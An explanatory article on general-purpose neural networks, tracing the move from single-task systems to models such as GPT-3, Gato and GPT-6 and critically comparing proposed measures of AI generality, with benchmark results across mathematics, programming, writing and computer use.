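# General-purpose neural networks: how broad are they, and is their generality growing?

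## From one network per task to one network for many

A general-purpose neural network is a single trained network that can do many kinds of tasks. The same network can draft a letter, write software, work through a mathematics problem and answer a question about a photograph without being retrained between requests. Until the late 2010s, most successful networks did one task each. Engineers built and tuned separate networks to label photographs, transcribe speech and translate English into German.

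Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now offer general-purpose networks to the public. It is hard to tell how general these networks are and whether each generation is more general than the last, partly because people use "one model" to describe quite differently engineered systems. Telling these systems apart takes some background on how networks learn.

### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and produces another list, such as a probability for each of a thousand possible labels. The weights start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. During training, a program measures how far each output is from the desired one, works out which small change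 to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and moves on to the next example. The network's skill lies in its weights, so two networks with the same layout but different weights can do entirely different things.

Training a large network usually begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict a very large and varied body of data. A language network mostly learns to predict the next fragment of text across millions of documents. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next fragment.

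Fine-tuning continues the training, and changes the weights again, on a smaller collection of examples chosen for some purpose, such as questions paired with good answers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that the standard practice at the time usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task.

In reinforcement learning, the network makes attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so no example answers are needed. In *Let's teach an LLM to play a game*, Brand (2026) trained a small language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Brand awarded 100 points for a solution and deducted 1 point for every legal move and 10 for every illegal one, so the highest score went to short solutions that kept to the rules. Where no simple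 rule can grade an answer, companies ask people to compare answers and turn their preferences into a score, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Some evidence suggests that breadth comes mainly from pretraining. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4's performance on professional and academic exams before and after the human-feedback stage. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions, and the report attributed the model's exam ability mainly to pretraining. That result is three years old, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning, so it may not hold for current models.

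### Text, pictures and sound as one sequence

Before a language network processes data, software cuts it into units called tokens. For text, a token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave GPT-2 a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They started with the 256 possible values of a byte and added tokens by merging pairs that often occur side by side. Because the vocabulary starts from every byte value, it can represent any string of characters.

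The network converts each token into a list of numbers, processes the sequence and returns a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. Software then picks one entry, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it: *p*(*x*) = ∏ *p*(*s*ₙ | *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ₋₁).

Nothing in this arrangement requires a token to stand for a word. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, describe how they fed pictures, video games and a robot arm into one sequence for a network named Gato:

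- Text became whole numbers from 0 to 31,999, one for each entry in a vocabulary of word pieces.
- Images became squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, and a small network turned each square into a list of numbers of the same length as the one for a text token.
- Button presses on a games console were whole numbers already.
- The forces on a robot's joints, which vary continuously, went onto a scale from −1 to 1, which the researchers divided into 1,024 steps and numbered from 32,000 upwards, just above the text.

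Engineers treat sound similarly, cutting a recording into short stretches and encoding each as a token. *TMT* (2024) extends this idea by treating speech, images and text as three "languages", so that captioning a photograph becomes a translation from image to text.

Even with a shared format, a network can be better at taking in some kinds of data than at producing them. Gato received images but was never trained to predict them. GPT-4 accepts images but returns only text.

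### From AlphaZero to GPT-4

In 2017 researchers at the AI company DeepMind published a method that worked on three board games without redesign. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, by playing against itself. Its network takes a board position and returns a set of move probabilities **p** and a forecast *v* of the result. A search through simulated continuations uses both to arrive at better move probabilities, **π**, and the game eventually ends in a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1. Training then reduces the quantity

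(*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

in which the first term pulls the forecast towards the real result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights θ from growing too large. No part of the formula refers to any particular game. The researchers also kept the same network layout and nearly all the same settings for the three games, and the chess version did not lose a single game in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program.

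However, they trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, starting from random weights each time. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, a trained shogi network cannot play Go well. Brand quotes a later AlphaZero paper on chess variants, in which researchers started from scratch for every rule change, and wonders why nobody trained one network to play them all. The question is fair, but the researchers chose to train the networks separately, and that choice does not show that a joint network would have failed.

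*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017), published six months before the AlphaZero paper, trained a single network on eight tasks at once: speech recognition, image labelling, image captioning, grammatical parsing and four directions of translation. Small sub-networks converted each kind of data into a common form, a shared body did most of the computing, and a command token such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree" selected the task. The network handled all eight tasks, but not as well as the best specialist systems. It scored 86% on the image-labelling test, against a record of 95%, and the researchers attributed the gap largely to a lack of tuning.

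Training on eight tasks required eight prepared datasets, and Radford and colleagues wanted to remove that requirement. They described the systems of 2019 as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists", and noted that the two most ambitious attempts at joint training had used 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. They instead trained a network to predict the text of web pages, which already contain examples of many tasks. Some pages have English sentences followed by French versions, and others have questions followed by answers, so a network that predicts them well has to learn some translation and some question-answering. A general network has to estimate *p*(output | input, task), whereas a single-task network estimates only *p*(output | input), and ordinary language can name the task inside the same sequence as the input. GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights and was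 trained on about 8 million web documents, matched or beat three of four comparison systems on a reading-comprehension test without using any of the test's 127,000 training examples.

GPT-3, described in a 2020 paper by Brown and colleagues, had 175 billion weights and made this way of working practical. A user describes the task in the prompt, the text the network continues, and may add worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests. The weights do not change. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score equalled or exceeded those of the best fine-tuned systems working under the same conditions. GPT-3 did poorly on other tests, including some on logical inference between sentences. The researchers left open whether it learns a new task from the examples or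 recognises one from pretraining.

In 2022, Gato extended the use of a single set of weights to physical action. The network had 1.2 billion weights and trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, holding conversations and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. It learned the control tasks by imitating recordings of other agents, most of which specialised in one task or environment. On more than 450 tasks, it scored above half of the expert's level, on a scale where random play counts as zero, but it still played Atari games worse than the agents it had imitated.

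GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported its abilities mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from law to physics, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 75.2% for the best earlier system, which had been tuned for that benchmark. With no specific training for either, it placed in about the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam but in the bottom twentieth on Codeforces, a competitive programming site.

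Later models handle more kinds of data and work in more ways. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a single network takes in and produces text, pictures and sound. Developers then used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI built computer use into GPT-5.4, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can combine scientific reasoning with the use of professional software.

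### A method, a network and a product

AlphaZero is a general method that people can apply to new problems, but each run produces a new network. GPT-3 and Gato are general networks, since each uses one set of weights for all its tasks. Some networks contain many sub-networks, only a few of which process any given token, but they still count as one network because training adjusts them together. A composite product, by contrast, puts several networks, and often other software such as a search engine or a calculator, behind one interface and one name.

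ChatGPT became the best-known composite product in August 2025, when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 under the heading "One unified system". The heading was accurate for the product, which combined several networks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. Smaller versions of the models took over when a user reached the usage limit.

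Complaints about uneven answers appeared within days, Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing at the University of Illinois, told the magazine he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one question to different models, though he could not confirm it.

OpenAI planned from the start to merge the parts, and has partly done so. In December 2025 it stopped automatic switching for users on its free and cheapest plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, now gave both the instant and the considered answers for Plus and Pro subscribers. The name a user selects is still a poor guide to which model answers. According to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, selecting "GPT-6" gives GPT-6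 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the highest, while users on the free plan get GPT-5.6 Luna.

A claim that "one model" does everything may mean that the tasks share a training method, a network's weights, or only a product. If they share only the method, each task needs its own training run, and nothing that the chess network learned can help the shogi network. Learning can carry over between tasks only where they share weights. If they share only the product, a company can add a component for each new field, so that the product does more things without any network inside it becoming more general. A benchmark score, similarly, applies to a particular network, at a particular setting, with whatever tools the testers allowed, and a customer using a product of the same name may reach a different network.

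Whether a system is one broad network or several narrow ones matters for explaining where its breadth comes from and for predicting what it will do with a task that nobody prepared it for. It matters less for some other purposes. An employer who wants invoices processed has little reason to care how many networks do the work, and five narrow networks that together cover a job compete with the person who holds it just as one broad network would.

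Outsiders often cannot check whether a system is one network or several. They can count the networks in Gato or AlphaZero from the published designs, but for most commercial systems they have to rely on the seller's description. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety, and the claim that GPT-4o is a single network comes from OpenAI itself.

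## What "general" means and how it is scored

Generality is the range of different kinds of task a system can do well. To say how general a system is, we must also say which tasks count and how well it has to do them. Breadth is the number and variety of fields in which the system meets that standard. Depth is how well it performs within one field, usually compared with people of a given skill level. AlphaZero's chess network had great depth but almost no breadth. Gato had plenty of breadth but played Atari games worse than the specialist agents it had imitated.

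Under these definitions, people could reasonably disagree about whether the most general system is one that does everything passably, one that does most things superbly and a few not at all, or one that knows little but learns quickly. Researchers have proposed scores that would rank the three differently.

### Rival definitions of general intelligence

Much of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for an AI system about as broadly capable as a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compared the main definitions of AGI and found that they measure different things.

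"Levels of AGI", a scheme from Google DeepMind, rates depth and breadth separately. AlphaZero would be deep and narrow and a chatbot broad and shallower, so neither has to rank above the other. According to Aguilera Briones, the scheme puts frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, on its first general level, "Emerging AGI". It lists no public system as having reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

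François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that are new to it, not how well it performs them. If two people play chess equally well, one after ten lessons and the other after ten years, the first has shown more intelligence by this definition. On this view, a long list of things a model can do is weak evidence of intelligence, because its developers may have obtained each skill by using a lot of training data. The definition is less useful to someone who only wants the task done, and it is hard to apply to commercial models because outsiders rarely know how much relevant training a model has had.

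To see how much the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones used each kind of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on capability levels, human psychological tests or learning efficiency. Economic definitions gave no verdict without evidence that the systems were replacing workers, and proponents of a sixth position reject yes-or-no verdicts. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, from sources published in 2024 and 2025, so newer models might fare differently. Still, the verdicts on the same systems differed because the definitions did, and better evidence about the systems would not have removed that disagreement.

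### Separating generality from capability

A plain average can also mislead, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has tasks spread evenly from difficulty 0 to 10. One system solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half of the tasks at every level, even the trivial ones. Both solve half of the test, but most people would call the first system a modest generalist and the second a patchy specialist.

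Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, use a curve from earlier research to tell such systems apart. The curve gives a system's success rate ψ(*h*) at each difficulty *h*. Capability is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Both imaginary systems have a capability of 5. Generality depends on the shape of the curve, and is highest when a system succeeds at everything up to some difficulty and fails beyond it. One way to measure the departure from that ideal starts from *H*, the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves, and calculates a spread:

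*S* = √(Ψ(2*H* − Ψ))

Generality is then 1/*S*. The system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has an *H* of 2.5 and a spread of 0, which is perfect generality. The patchy system has an *H* of 5 and a spread of 5. A third system that solves everything up to difficulty 8 also has a spread of 0, so it is more capable than the first but equally general. Measuring capability and generality separately can show that a new model is more capable without being more general, or the reverse.

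High generality in this sense also makes a system predictable. Someone who knows how hard a task is can tell whether the system will manage it, which is impossible with the patchy system.

The method needs a measure of difficulty. Some tasks have an obvious one, such as the number of items to remember or the size of a maze, but writing a contract and repairing a program are much harder to place on one scale. If researchers use difficulty for people, a network's abilities may look uneven only because different tasks are hard for it. They can instead use the success rates of existing models, but then the scale changes whenever they add new models.

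### Ten abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AI against people instead of on a common scale of difficulty. It defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the versatility and the proficiency of its thinking. The score is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on test scores, and that underlies most major intelligence tests. Ten broad abilities from the theory each count for 10% of the score. A system that passes all the tasks scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

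They applied the scheme to GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025, with these results:

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Evaluate an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flight connections | 0 | 7 |
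| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the ending of a story from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether two rhythms match | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
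| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The total more than doubled, and 19 of the 30 added points came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Three abilities did not improve. Neither model could store new information from one day to the next, and neither earned any of the four points for avoiding invented facts. Marks also varied within each ability. GPT-5 earned all four points for transcribing speech but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. In on-the-spot reasoning, it earned full marks for deduction and planning but none for a card-sorting test in which the player has to infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

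This profile is far more informative than a single pass mark, and anyone can repeat the tasks by hand. The total needs more careful interpretation. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but nothing in the psychological theory shows that hearing matters exactly as much as reasoning. The tests also stop at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a successor that proves new theorems would score no higher there. Because the researchers designed the scheme around what one person can do, they left out physical skills and specialised economic know-how, and they warn against using the score to predict automation.

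A test designed for people also may not isolate the same ability in a machine. Psychologists can treat a person's ability to repeat a list of digits as a sign of broader ability because scores on such tasks are correlated in people, but a network might repeat the list perfectly for reasons unrelated to anything else it does.

The scores also apply to particular versions and settings. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which uses the router, so the 57% is the score of a composite product and not necessarily of one network. They gave GPT-4 a zero for vision and wrote that it could not perceive images. OpenAI's technical report described a GPT-4 that accepts images, so they presumably tested a version without that feature.

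### A stricter average

With ten equal weights, a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new long-term memories. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that such a system is not general, because in both people and machines one missing faculty can hold back the others. Someone who cannot remember what happened an hour ago will struggle with a long project, however good their reasoning. Fourati therefore proposes replacing the ordinary average with a generalized mean. For *n* abilities with scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

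*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is lower still for uneven scores, and as *p* falls without limit the result approaches the lowest score.

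Take two imaginary systems with ten abilities each. One scores 60 in all ten. The other scores 100 in five and 20 in the remaining five, so that both average 60:

| Exponent *p* | Ten scores of 60 | Five of 100, five of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 60 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 52 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 60 | 45 |
| −0.5 | 60 | 38 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 60 | 33 |
| Without limit | 60 | 20 |

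The geometric mean of the uneven system is √(100 × 20) ≈ 45, and its harmonic mean is 2 / (1/100 + 1/20) ≈ 33. The even system scores 60 for any exponent.

Fourati's proposed score is the average of *M*(*p*) over all exponents from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, which comes to about 45 for the uneven system above. On the profiles from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with an ordinary average of 27%, and GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 58%. (Fourati's 58% is one point above the original figure.) The relative improvement between the models is larger on this score, where GPT-5's result is more than three times GPT-4's, than on the ordinary average, where it is about twice as high.

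The 24% figure is fragile, however. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with 10⁻⁶. GPT-5 has one zero, for memory storage, and its geometric mean of 16% depends heavily on that replacement. If a zero counted as 1% instead, which is reasonable when the original marks are so coarse, the geometric mean would be about 39% and the integrated score about 36%. The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities, because splitting any ability into enough pieces will eventually uncover a zero. When Fourati applied the geometric mean to the parts of GPT-5's on-the-spot reasoning, that ability fell from 70% to 19%, or to 5% without weights.

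Fourati cites similar percentages on hard reasoning benchmarks as outside support. For example, GPT-4's 7% is close to its score of about 6% on one of them. This is weak evidence because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability measure different things, and the two can be close by chance.

Whether weaknesses should count so heavily depends on the work. Managing a project takes memory, planning and judgement together, so a gap in any one spoils the result. Software used for translation, however, doesn't need a sense of rhythm. The stricter average suits work that needs several abilities at once, and the ordinary average suits a set of unrelated tasks. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends publishing both averages.

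### Which tasks, what weights and how much computing

All of these scores depend on choices made before the test began, such as how much weight to give each ability. If reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge together made up 60% of the total instead of 30%, with the other seven abilities sharing the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74% instead of 57%. If those three made up only 10%, it would score 46%.

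Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this dependence is unavoidable. Majumdar writes a claim of generality as AGI(*A* | *T*, μ, Π, *B*), where *A* is the system, *T* the set of tasks, μ the weight or frequency of each task, Π the rule for scoring, and *B* a budget of computing, memory, practice, time and tools. Without the four items after the bar, the claim has no definite meaning.

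The choice of weights can determine whether a system passes a standard. Unless a system scores the same on every task, it does better on one task than on another. If the standard is set between those two scores, the system passes when all the weight is on the task it does better and fails when all the weight is on the other. Less extreme changes in the weights move the score in the same way, as they do for GPT-5.

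Requiring a good average under every possible weighting means judging a system by its lowest average. Majumdar shows that this equals the system's score on its worst task, since one possible weighting puts all the weight on that task. The generalized mean approaches the same number as *p* falls without limit. This score is well defined but nearly useless for a large set of tasks, because a single impossible task would give every system the lowest mark.

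The examples, time and tools a model is given matter just as much. GPT-3, for example, did better on general-knowledge questions when the prompt included worked examples. A model with an hour and a calculator may pass a test that the same model would fail with ten seconds and no tools. When a newer generation of models outscores an older one, the gain may therefore come from more examples, time or tools rather than greater generality.

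Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its general status, but the proof supports a weaker claim. Suppose the standard allows a system to fail 5% of tasks. The proof makes the system fall short by moving more than 5% of the weight onto a task it fails. A tiny change has that effect only on a system that was barely passing. Systems that pass by more can withstand larger changes, so the margin is worth reporting along with the verdict.

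The paper also argues from classical results in logic that no computer program can correctly certify the generality of every possible system. Researchers can still test a particular model on a sample of tasks and estimate how often it succeeds.

Generality depends on which tasks are measured, but that does not make it arbitrary. A person's fitness also depends on whether one measures sprinting or swimming, and doctors still find fitness a useful idea. A model's improvement on a single benchmark may be narrow, but an improvement that holds under many sensible choices of tasks and weights is unlikely to be a product of any one choice.

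### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues think that AI researchers should try to measure generality instead of intelligence. They observe that psychologists and neuroscientists have never agreed on what intelligence is. They also found that models that did better on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which many people treat as a test of intelligence, did not reliably do better on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences, or on practical tests such as extracting names from text.

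In their main argument, Dhar and colleagues separate three assumptions that people tend to make together. Generality is the aim of building a system that does well across many tasks. Stability is the belief that some fixed list of tasks can represent all the others. Realism is the belief that good performance comes from an inner property called intelligence. They illustrate the difference with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains for average performance across all three sports. The second prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" that would produce skill at every sport, and finds that the sports make incompatible demands. Since the first engineer succeeds without assuming a fixed list or an inner property, they conclude that evaluation needs only generality.

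If testers draw *n* tasks independently from the work that a system will face, the error in its estimated average performance is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. The error from testing on 100 tasks is therefore about a tenth of the error from testing on one.

Much of this is persuasive. Buyers want to know what a system can do for them, and a changing sample of tasks is harder to exhaust than one famous benchmark. But the argument has several weak points:

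- Dhar and colleagues first define generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks. Later they argue, correctly, that an average cannot tell apart systems with very different strengths, and switch to a measure of spread. These are two definitions, and a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.
- Their formula for spread does not work as they intend. It measures how widely a system's successes scatter around their average difficulty, so a system that solves everything up to a high difficulty gets a large spread simply for being capable. In the imaginary test above, the system that solves everything up to difficulty 8 would receive a slightly lower generality score than the system that solves half of the tasks at every level.
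- The robot example assumes its conclusion. If handball, badminton and polo make incompatible demands, they should trouble the engineer who trains one robot for all three as much as the engineer who looks for athletic intelligence.
- Someone still has to choose the distribution of tasks, which raises much the same problem as choosing a fixed list. The statistical result holds only if testers draw tasks at random from the right distribution, whereas most designers of benchmarks pick them by hand. It would also support an intelligence test with many parts just as well.

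The idea of an inner property is worth keeping, at least as a hypothesis. If models' scores on very different tests rise and fall together, a single hidden quantity might predict how a model will do on a test that nobody has run yet. Dhar and colleagues reply that overlapping demands between tasks could produce the same pattern, and that the word "intelligence" would then add nothing. Researchers have to examine the scores to find out whether such a quantity exists, and they cannot do that if their evaluation excludes it by definition. "Generality" is the better word for what a system can be seen to do, but it does not explain why the system can do it.

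### Five ways in which generality could grow

Each of these definitions suggests a different test of whether generality is growing, and a model can pass some tests while failing others.

Coverage grows when a system reaches the stated standard in more fields. Majumdar's condition is that the system should pass a task drawn from the set with a probability of at least, say, 95%. In the profiles from Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities and GPT-5 on only one, so coverage grew between them. Developers can increase coverage by adding training data for each new field, even if nothing learned in one field helps in another.

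A system becomes more even when the gaps between its abilities shrink, but whether they have shrunk can depend on the measure. In the same two profiles, with each ability scored from 0 to 100, the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread) rose from about 27 for GPT-4 to about 31 for GPT-5, so the newer model was slightly more uneven in absolute terms. But its average score had doubled, so the standard deviation fell from about 100% of the average to about 55%, and Fourati's score, which counts weaknesses heavily, rose. A claim that models are becoming more or less even is therefore clear only if the measure is specified.

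Abilities move together when models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others too. Psychologists call the human version of this pattern, in which all test scores correlate positively, a positive manifold. The pattern is a property of a group of models, so it can't be seen in a single model's profile. It also differs from evenness, because a family of models might improve at mathematics, law and translation together while all of them remained poor at remembering.

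Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Measuring it requires training one copy of a system on some tasks, leaving another copy without that training, and comparing the two on new tasks of a different kind. Majumdar includes a similar comparison among the conditions for AGI, to exclude a system that is only a collection of unrelated skills, but draws the new tasks from the same mix as the training tasks. High scores on a wide range of tasks are not enough to show transfer, because a collection of unrelated skills could produce the same scores.

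Finally, a system may become better at unfamiliar tasks, which its training did not prepare it for. This is closest to Chollet's idea of intelligence. In Majumdar's version, the system must become competent at a new task within a limited amount of practice. A separate condition requires it to cope with small changes to a task it already does, such as a reworded question. Coverage can make this growth hard to see, because the more a model has read and practised, the fewer tasks are unfamiliar to it. Outsiders who do not know what was in its training data may also think it worked out an answer that it had learned in training.

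## What single models can now do across fields

The simplest way to check whether coverage is growing is to give an older and a newer model the same tests in several fields. OpenAI did so for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web (2026) reported the company's scores for mathematics, programming and scientific work, and OpenAI gave those for operating a computer in its launch announcement:

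| Kind of task | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| Programming | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Scientific work | Science-workflow test | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.6% |

Astra did better on all four. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because one test's typical task may be far harder than another's. The table also leaves out work that a program cannot easily check, such as prose.

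### Writing and persuasion

Researchers can test writing by measuring its effect on readers or by asking readers to judge it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, measured this effect and found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

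Canvassers are a demanding comparison because they raise money for a living, and a donation is better evidence of persuasion than a change of opinion on a questionnaire. The headline results compare AI with people, not newer models with older ones, so they show how persuasive AI is but not how fast it is improving. Persuasive arguments can also be inaccurate or badly written.

Evidence about prose quality is much thinner. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it described the model's writing as "more direct and specific", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Every, a company whose 30-person team tries new models on its own work, called the same model "a real step back for writing". The newsletter thezvi quoted Every's verdict and also a user who thought Astra wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models. All three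 are impressions, one of them from the seller, and they are not enough to show whether the new model writes better than the last one.

Professional writing is easier to test, because a client's brief supplies a standard. In Harvey LAB-AA, a model receives a detailed brief for a legal task, finds the relevant facts in several documents and produces work that must meet every requirement. Work with a serious factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That ratio is hard to interpret without the pass rates, since a model could double a rival's rate by passing 10% of assignments or 80%.

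### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with definite answers that a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), in July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest level. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models from one another.

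The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. Those errors cannot explain much of the rise, because a perfect solver would still have scored 58% even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right.

Somebody already knows the answer to every benchmark problem, but nobody knew whether the Riemann Hypothesis was true. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would tightly constrain how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. In August 2026, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress on a related problem but had not proved the hypothesis. In October,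 Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) described an AI proof of a weaker statement. Human experts had worked through the proof.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how they divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations to replace it. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, and Alpöge credits it with the crucial steps near the end.

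He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. He did not publish a proof that people can read, and said a machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean can confirm that the steps are valid, but someone also has to confirm that the theorem in the code is really the Riemann Hypothesis.

A day later the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of definitions and theorems, certified the proof in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They reported four checks:

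- The statement of the hypothesis is the one already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves that statement and not an easier one.
- Several proof checkers, by different programmers and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

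Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published separate checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he found that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every function to which mathematicians have extended it.

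The checking is extensive, but programs did nearly all of it. Alpöge acknowledged that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation to help others follow the methods. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

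The proof is limited evidence of coverage. It was joint work, and Alpöge chose the approach. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reported that he worked with a model Anthropic had not yet released, so the proof does not show what any publicly available model can do. There may also be a human proof to compare it with. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, mathematicians are still examining a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to colleagues months earlier.

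### Images, screens and robots

Operating a computer combines vision with planning, since the model has to find the right button or cell on a screen and then act on it. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests this, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task, and GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes. OpenAI estimated the times by simulation. The gain in accuracy is modest, and users may care more about the added speed.

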